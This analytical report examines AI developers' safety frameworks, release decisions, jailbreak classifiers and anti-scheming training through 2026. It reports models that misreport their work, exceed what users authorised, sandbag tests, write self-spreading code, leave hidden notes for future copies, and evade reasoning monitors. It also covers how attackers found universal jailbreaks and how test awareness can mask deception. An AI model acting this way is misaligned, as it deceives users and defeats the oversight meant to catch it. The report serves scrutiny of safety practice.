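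Counting a framework's clauses can miss an overall improvement. In the newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found the new text clearly better, partly because it took misalignment inside the company seriously, where the old one had a single frustrating sentence on alignment. The critic also thought the safeguards section was too vague to be much of a commitment. Both judgements seem right. The revision introduced the rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so OpenAI added an important protection and then interpreted it narrowly within a year.

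The revision's best-known clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

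The argument for this is reasonable. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40%. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filters will mostly annoy its legitimate customers.

But the same example shows that the condition about staying ahead of the rival is weak, because OpenAI could drop from 95% to 45% and still satisfy it. The decision would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement, made while it is losing customers, that overall risk has not meaningfully increased. If a third company sets its standard by OpenAI's, it can now go lower too. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all had provisions that judge risk relative to what other companies do, so one careless developer could lead several others to loosen their rules without any of them breaking a promise. The requirement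 to announce the change is probably the most valuable part of OpenAI's clause, because it at least lets outsiders see this process begin.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy required a matching set of protections for each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't have them ready in time. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety, followed by a roadmap and risk reports, and puts the commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix.

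Anthropic's main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and its rivals do not, the most dangerous models still get built, by people who worry less about them. Holden Karnofsky's other reason, that the old rule put pressure on staff to find that models were not dangerous, is in some ways more persuasive, because a promise to stop is useless if that pressure corrupts the test meant to trigger it.

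Anthropic could have made the competitive argument in 2023, when it made the promise. OpenAI was already ahead of it, and nobody expected every rival to stop. Keeping the promise later required a greater sacrifice. Critics had predicted this. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said, after the change, that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader reasonably replied by asking where he had said so in advance.

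Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. As Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's text always allowed the company to revise it, and earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post recalls that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later abandon.

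Anthropic benefited from that impression, because outsiders gave it credit for a constraint it had never fully accepted. Recruits, officials and journalists heard a promise to stop, while the exceptions appeared only in the policy's details. I don't think this shows that the staff were insincere, since the employees who said such things probably believed them.

Even supporters of responsible scaling policies had counted on the promise to pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of them, argued that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if protective measures came too late. A pause is now less likely than the policy's old text implied, though the actual likelihood may not have changed.

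Anthropic was more open about this decision than companies usually are, explaining it at length the same day, but its account was incomplete. It publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its recent revisions, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, by far the largest revision. Zhu found 86 significant changes in 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were new. Anthropic never identified some changes in its explanation, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

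Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI's second policy serves a similar purpose, and the company says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. As a result, the promises people quote may not be the ones a government can enforce, though it may be sensible for companies to avoid turning every ambition into a legal duty.

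### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

A company facing an expensive promise can keep it, break it openly or rewrite it. It will keep the promise only if:

cost of keeping it < cost of breaking it, and cost of keeping it < cost of rewriting it

Suppose a pause would cost a company $500 million. Openly breaking its promise to pause would cost $800 million in lawsuits and lost staff and customers, but rewriting the promise and publishing a thoughtful essay about the change would cost only $100 million. The company would pause if it couldn't rewrite the promise, but because it can, it rewrites instead. The promise then binds it only to safeguards that cost less than $100 million, however much an open breach would cost.

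This fits what happened at Anthropic, which kept its jailbreak classifiers but dropped its promise to pause. It also suggests why frameworks have some value. Many useful safeguards, such as monitoring, access controls and better tests, fall below the limit, and a public promise makes it harder for a busy manager to put them off. Companies are most likely to drop the protections that cost as much as a long delay, and those may be the ones that matter in the worst cases.

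A total ban on revision would not solve this, because companies wrote the first frameworks when they knew little about the models they would be testing, and some of the old rules deserved to go. Anthropic released four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, and Zhu traced one of them in full and found only five significant changes. It would be better to make bad revisions harder while keeping good ones easy. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every significant change and whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, so that readers can see what the company has given up. A waiting period would also help, because a company that had to announce a weaker rule six months before using it couldn't easily write an exception for a model it already wanted to sell.

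OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI said it was already applying tougher safeguards than before. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The test of the new version will be whether it keeps the current requirement that OpenAI "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

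## Whether safety findings have changed release decisions

A safety framework is really tested when a company has a finished model, a worrying test result and customers waiting. The company can decide not to release the model, release it with added filters or limited access, or release it as planned and describe the result in a system card.

Journalists tend to treat all three as caution. Telling them apart requires knowing what the tests found, what the framework required, what the company did, what it gave up by doing so, and whether it had another reason to do the same thing.

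### Who makes the decision

At most of the largest developers, the executives responsible for revenue also decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The table draws on two Future of Life Institute comparisons of the safety frameworks in force in late 2025. Some of those frameworks have since changed.

| Company | Who decides | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
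| OpenAI | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, which approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | The company's AGI Safety Council, periodically |
| Meta | A leadership team whose members the framework does not name | Nobody named |
| xAI | Not specified | Nobody named |

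Anthropic gives safety the most formal weight. One of its two decision-makers has the job of reducing catastrophic risk. In 2024 Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is senior enough to resist the chief executive but also owns part of the company whose products he is judging. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in it.

xAI's framework is at the other extreme. It allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has revealed, so even a bad result need not stop a release.

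None of these arrangements lets an outsider veto a release. The Future of Life Institute also found no written rule requiring OpenAI to tell any outside body when its tests show an unacceptable level of risk.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. In one small trial, Anthropic had asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored about 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63%. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, though it did not conclude that the model had. Its policy at the time required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

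Anthropic added filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests and tightened security around the model's weights. There is no public sign that these measures delayed the launch.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them on the same day, which suggests that the test results mattered. A general wish to look careful doesn't explain the difference, since the two models had the same managers, lawyers and publicists. Cost might explain some of it, because filters are a bigger burden on a cheap model with many users. But Anthropic later applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute.

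The finding changed the safeguards, but Anthropic also narrowed the security that ASL-3 required just before it had to meet that standard. Version 2.2 of its policy, published eight days before the launch, no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to the systems that handle the weights.

Eight weeks later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system met its High threshold for biology, but it applied the rating as a precaution. Its framework then required stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and monitored conversations for signs of weapons work. It announced the rating and launched the product on the same day.

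In both cases the companies acted before they had proof, as a sensible framework should require. They also had the safeguards ready, so they gave up relatively little by acting. Neither case shows what the company would have done if it had gotten the same result six months before the filters were finished.

Precautionary ratings also become less burdensome after the first. When OpenAI rated GPT-5 High for biology in August 2025, it could reuse much of what it had built for ChatGPT agent. Such ratings can therefore become routine, which is good for safety but makes each later one weaker evidence that the company gave something up.

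That July, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, saying that it needed more safety tests. Caution made sense because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI released the model in August, and the researchers wrote that this result had contributed to the decision. This is one of the few cases where a company has described a safety test as a reason to go ahead, and the testing probably delayed the release by only a few weeks.

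### Apollo Research's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Apollo found that this version did so more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading code, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company.

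Anthropic published this advice in the system card. The company believed that the behaviour came mostly from the early version's broader tendency to follow harmful instructions too readily. Anthropic's own staff had seen the same problem, and the company said later versions had largely fixed it. The scenarios were also artificial, and Apollo thought many of the model's schemes would have failed in practice.

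Anthropic did not sell the version Apollo had tested, so it did not ignore the warning. But the warning did not stop a release, because Anthropic was still training the model, had found the fault independently and would presumably have fixed it anyway. Apollo's work may have added urgency, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. For the final version, the system card relies on Anthropic's own judgement that the behaviour was about as common as in other models on sale.

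Anthropic's policy did not require it to follow Apollo's advice, because the policy's thresholds at the time covered what a model could do rather than how willing it was to deceive. If the two had disagreed about the final version, Anthropic could have released the model without breaking a promise.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale after its tests found a large jump in the ability to attack software. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, mainly companies that make or defend widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

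Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. In 2024 and 2025, the policy set no capability threshold for cyberattacks and only listed them among abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to keep that list.

Anthropic therefore imposed the most dramatic restriction in its history voluntarily. This is better evidence of its motives than compliance with a rule would be, because it could have sold the model widely without breaking its commitments. But it is weaker evidence that safety frameworks influence release decisions, and a critic could reasonably ask what the policy was for if it didn't cover the most dangerous ability Anthropic had found in any of its models.

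Voluntary restraint is also easy to end. Anthropic could have made the model available to everyone a month later without having to explain how it had met any written standard.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed its own framework in its decision on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, and the framework required stronger safeguards before release. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development, even though the model had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

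OpenAI then released Astra in stages. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad launch but let only a limited group of testers use the model's full power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating only two days before launch, so the rating cannot have prompted the company to build the safeguards. When OpenAI announced the rating, it also said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. By September, the rating and the approval were practically one decision. The more important decision had come in August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and began to act as though Astra might reach it.

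Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, is harsher, saying that OpenAI released the model "anyway" and linking the launch to the company's talk of "years of research and big bets". The word "anyway" is a little unfair, because OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. But the size of the investment is a fair worry, because the people who judged the safeguards knew how much the company stood to lose if they found them inadequate.

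The finding clearly changed how OpenAI released Astra. Customers got a model that refuses some tasks it can do, and fewer people got the strongest version. It is unknown whether any result short of disaster would have kept Astra off the market.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Later that month OpenAI did withhold a model, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company said the model had fallen short on safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised it to do and with how it reported its work to them afterwards.

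Neither fault matches a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, none of which covers honesty about finished work. The framework does call for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is High or Critical in one of these areas. That report would have been hard to write for a model that had Astra's hacking skills and exceeded its instructions. But OpenAI's public explanation was about the model's behaviour, which the company could judge to be bad without a framework.

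Customers wouldn't have liked it either, because a business that lets an agent into its email and databases wants the agent to stay within its instructions and admit what it has done. Safety and product quality were both reasons for the same decision, so the decision is weak evidence of which OpenAI would choose if they conflicted. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only an improvement to its best product.

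In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update, GPT-6.1. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.1 was delayed because its developers needed time to meet internal safety standards. Readers can partly check that explanation against the new model's system card. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

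This fault resembles one of the two for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model was compared with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it may well be a great improvement on the scrapped model. But it was worse in this respect than GPT-6, which was already on sale, and OpenAI still released it. The company either set its release threshold below GPT-6's standard of reporting or decided that other improvements outweighed the decline. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell which.

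Other findings did change how OpenAI released GPT-6.2. When tests showed that the model was easier to jailbreak, the company adjusted what the model would refuse and planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement, meaning it helps the company's researchers about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The framework requires only stronger security at that level, but OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment.

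Some of the most worrying results had no equally visible effect. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter's author, sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to stop its models evading these monitors. He also thinks unchanged alignment scores are bad news, because scores become more misleading as models get better at spotting a test.

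When evidence about a model's risks is mixed, a company can honestly choose the rating that lets it proceed. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model may have recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI kept the biology rating at High and began preparing for Critical.

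### What the companies cited in November

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI separately called for stronger limits on AI. Grande (2026) reports that they pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards.

GPT-6.1 is an example of safety findings changing a release decision at OpenAI. Anthropic instead postponed the start of pre-training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* first calls this a delayed release and later a delay to pre-training. The second description is correct, and the difference matters because no finished model was waiting for approval.

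By Amodei's account, no safety finding prompted the delay either, so it is not a case of test results changing a release. He stressed that the delay was proactive and was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern about one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it was meant to allow more time to improve the model's security and alignment. Delaying training may do more for safety than delaying release, since an untrained model cannot cause an accident inside the company.

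Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mythos is a plausible example. Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's ordinary releases respond to commercial pressure. In September, soon after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter Astra's success (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, launched flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, 2026).

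This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because a company can want a limit on how fast everyone develops AI and still keep pace with its competitors until there is one. But it does suggest that competition usually determines when a company launches a model, and that safety findings affect what it launches. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 just days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Other reasons to hold a model back

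Scarce computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic charged its partners five times as much per word as for its best public model, so Mythos was probably expensive to run. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users could keep the model for a few rich customers and describe the restriction as responsible. Scarcity explains the other cases poorly, because filters and monitoring use additional computing power, and GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that OpenAI continued to sell.

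Even for Mythos, Anthropic's behaviour gives some evidence against the theory that it restricted access to save computing power. It could have limited demand through high prices alone, without excluding willing buyers. It also gave away a large amount of free use, which a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to do. A shortage may have made the decision easier without being the reason for it.

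A second explanation is fear of the law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a violation would also help anyone suing after an accident. SB 53 cannot explain the decisions about Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because California had not passed it when Anthropic and OpenAI released them. It could explain some of the care over Astra. It explains less about Mythos, because Anthropic said that its policy had not required the restriction, although selling a powerful hacking tool to everyone would also have put the company at risk of ordinary lawsuits.

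Restricting access to a model can also protect a company's commercial position. Rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and a model with few users is harder to copy this way. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation when it released GPT-6.2. Restricting access to Mythos would have protected Anthropic's lead as well as the world's software.

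Publicity better explains why companies announce that they are withholding a model than why they withhold it. A company can use the announcement to present its model as powerful and itself as responsible, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI gained less from withholding GPT-6.1, because it had to admit that its newest agent exceeded its instructions, two months after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another failure would have been very damaging, so the company had a strong reputational reason not to release the model. This motive still favours safety, because keeping a bad model off the market protects users equally whether the company acts from fear of scandal or from conscience.

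These explanations can all be partly true. Executives rarely have a single reason for an expensive decision, and a safety finding may matter most when the other reasons are closely balanced. The decisions in the 2025 ratings cases are the hardest to explain without the safety findings, while the Mythos decision has the most alternative explanations.

### Objections that nobody announces

A list of known cases makes companies look more responsive to safety findings than they are. Companies have good reason to publicize a decision to hold a model back after a warning, but outsiders usually never hear about it when a company overrules a warning and nothing goes wrong.

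The distortion could be large. Suppose safety staff object to twenty releases. Managers accept five of the objections and announce four of those decisions. They overrule the other fifteen, and someone leaks one of those decisions. The public then knows of five cases, and the company listened in four of them (80%), although it listened in only five of all twenty (25%).

One overruled objection probably became public only because the release failed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users found that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It then admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had gone ahead because the new version did well in automated tests and trial users liked it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such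 problems as a reason to block a launch.

More recently, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relayed an Axios investigation from November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources. Employees at both companies doubted that the unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared that their leaders would put profit first. Several models had reportedly hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. These fears show that the published cases are a small part of what staff argue about, but they come from unnamed people and concern future decisions, so they aren't evidence that anyone has overruled a particular objection.

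OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The latter point applies to every case in this section, because withholding a model from the public protects against misuse by customers but does much less about a misaligned model that the company's own researchers are already using.

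The public record also understates how much safety findings affect releases. Companies seldom publish launch dates in advance, so they can delay a model by a month without outsiders noticing. Engineers also fix many faults during training, as Anthropic did with an early version of Opus 4, and most of these fixes never appear in a system card. They could be the largest benefit of safety testing, but they are also the hardest to give a company credit for, because it would have fixed many of the same faults just to make a better product.

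### How often a finding made a difference

The table includes the cases for which there is enough evidence to say what changed.

| Model | Did the framework require the change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Released with new filters and tighter security |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4 | No | Trained further and never sold in that form |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes, once OpenAI chose the High rating | Released with stronger safeguards |
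| OpenAI's open-weight model | No | Released a few weeks late after more tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Offered only to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Released with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold covered the stated faults | Never released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Partly | Released with tighter access and more monitoring |

Safety findings kept two models, Mythos and GPT-6.1, from general release and changed the conditions of four releases that went ahead. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model to get more results, which then favoured release. The case of the early Opus 4 falls somewhere between a changed release and ordinary engineering.

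During the same eighteen months, frontier developers released dozens of other models and updates. For most of these, the public evidence of safety testing is a document that reports the results and explains why the company could proceed. Sometimes a result led to further work without affecting the launch. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's tests, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In at least two cases, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the company released the model after interpreting its own rule in a way that required less.

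Every change that a safety framework clearly required was a condition on releasing a model. Executives withheld two models from general sale, but they did so for reasons outside the frameworks' thresholds and could have decided otherwise. Frameworks have therefore been fairly good at getting safeguards added to products that companies already planned to sell, but no public case shows a framework keeping a finished model off the market against its developer's wishes.

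## Whether the research reaches deployed systems and works there

Safety frameworks have mostly led companies to add safeguards to models they were going to sell anyway. Those safeguards lower risk only if they work and the model would have done harm without them. For a few safeguards, companies have published enough figures for readers to trace the research from the first paper to the product.

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

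The best-documented example is Anthropic's anti-jailbreak classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and they mix in harmless material from contractors.

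They use all this to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any question on a forbidden subject. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. One appeared to, but only because a software error let the model write up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged its answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it unusable as a product.

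A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test that used techniques missing from its training data. The same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The new version raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But as of January 2025, the paid attackers had not targeted this version. They had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier system, which withstood them but was not practical for Anthropic to sell.

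People later broke this kind of system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers sent 695,000 queries to a system of the older design and found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got useful answers to more than five of the target questions. Four of the attacks worked on every question, and attackers needed 27 hours on average to find one. A determined attacker can keep trying, so their chance of success can be higher than the 5% of attempts that a 95% block rate lets through.

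Anthropic's researchers then redesigned the system. They had the classifier check each answer together with the request that led to it, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. Next they added a classifier that uses less computing power to screen conversations first and pass only the suspicious ones to the more demanding classifier. Finally they replaced the screening classifier with a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power.

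| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged together with request | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older design still added about 24%. This greatly reduces the alignment tax and makes it much harder for another developer to claim that such filters cost too much. OpenAI also uses a filter that is cheap to run followed by a more expensive one, although this doesn't show that either company copied the other.

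The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found one serious weakness in the last version, in about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the bounty rules during the project. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but they measured the older design's rate at 0.073%.

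Outsiders have checked this work more than most company safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have all attacked versions of the system. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a low-compute classifier first, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. But the rates in the table come from Anthropic's own programme, in which the company chose the questions and used language models to grade the answers.

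Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less accurate. In one experiment, two methods of disguising requests and answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have trouble using a model that makes so many mistakes.

### How much harm a filter prevents

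A filter can prevent only the harm that the model would otherwise have helped someone do. The best public evidence on how much models help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

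Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Taken at face value, this means a perfect filter on those models would not have lowered the completion rate.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

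That range makes a big difference to the value of a filter. Suppose ten people trying to make a weapon would succeed using the internet alone, and a filter removes 95% of the extra help a model gives. If the model would multiply successes by 1.4 without the filter, the filter prevents about four of them. If the model would multiply them by 2.6, the filter prevents about 15. For a future model that would multiply them by ten, the same filter would prevent about 86.

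The trial also suggests that companies' cheaper tests can exaggerate the danger. The models available to its participants included Claude Opus 4, which had greatly improved people's written plans in a small trial by Anthropic. Planning is easier than laboratory work, which depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the larger trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

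None of this is a good reason to remove the filters. The models in the trial are more than a year old, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A filter is also a precaution, and a company that waited for proof of harm before building one would be too late to prevent that harm.

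None of the researchers worked for an AI developer. They registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic's classifiers run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so they don't restrict anyone who downloads an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap had been shrinking. If so, by the summer of 2026 anyone could probably download a model as capable as those in the biology trial.

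Filters on closed models therefore mostly delay attackers' access to help from AI rather than prevent it. A delay of several months can be valuable if people use it to strengthen defenses, for example by repairing software flaws or by getting companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Some research could also make open-weight models safer. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others can often restore it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to hold up better. But whoever trains the open model has to choose to do this, and a closed developer can't ensure that they will by building an excellent filter. Bengio and colleagues consider safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

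This limit matters most for misuse, because a criminal can switch to another model. It matters less for misalignment inside a frontier developer, where the danger comes from the company's own most capable systems, so making those systems safer can help directly.

### Training models not to deceive

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published results from training meant to stop models from "scheming", or pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes measuring this through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In a simple form of deception, a model claims to have finished a job it has not done.

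The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid strategic deception and require the model to report violations, and to refuse and explain the problem if it cannot comply. The researchers wanted to give the model a reason to be honest, because punishing it for each lie might only teach it to lie more carefully.

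The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 settings that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI also tested the models on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the improvement was much smaller on the test that most resembled ordinary use.

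One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. To check whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added them. Awareness of tests rose after both the training against scheming and ordinary capability training.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 13%. If training then only helps it recognise 98% of tests, they will measure 0.4%. The measured rate would fall exactly as o3's did, but the model would be no more honest with customers. OpenAI says growing awareness of tests could explain some of its result, but the scores alone can't show how much.

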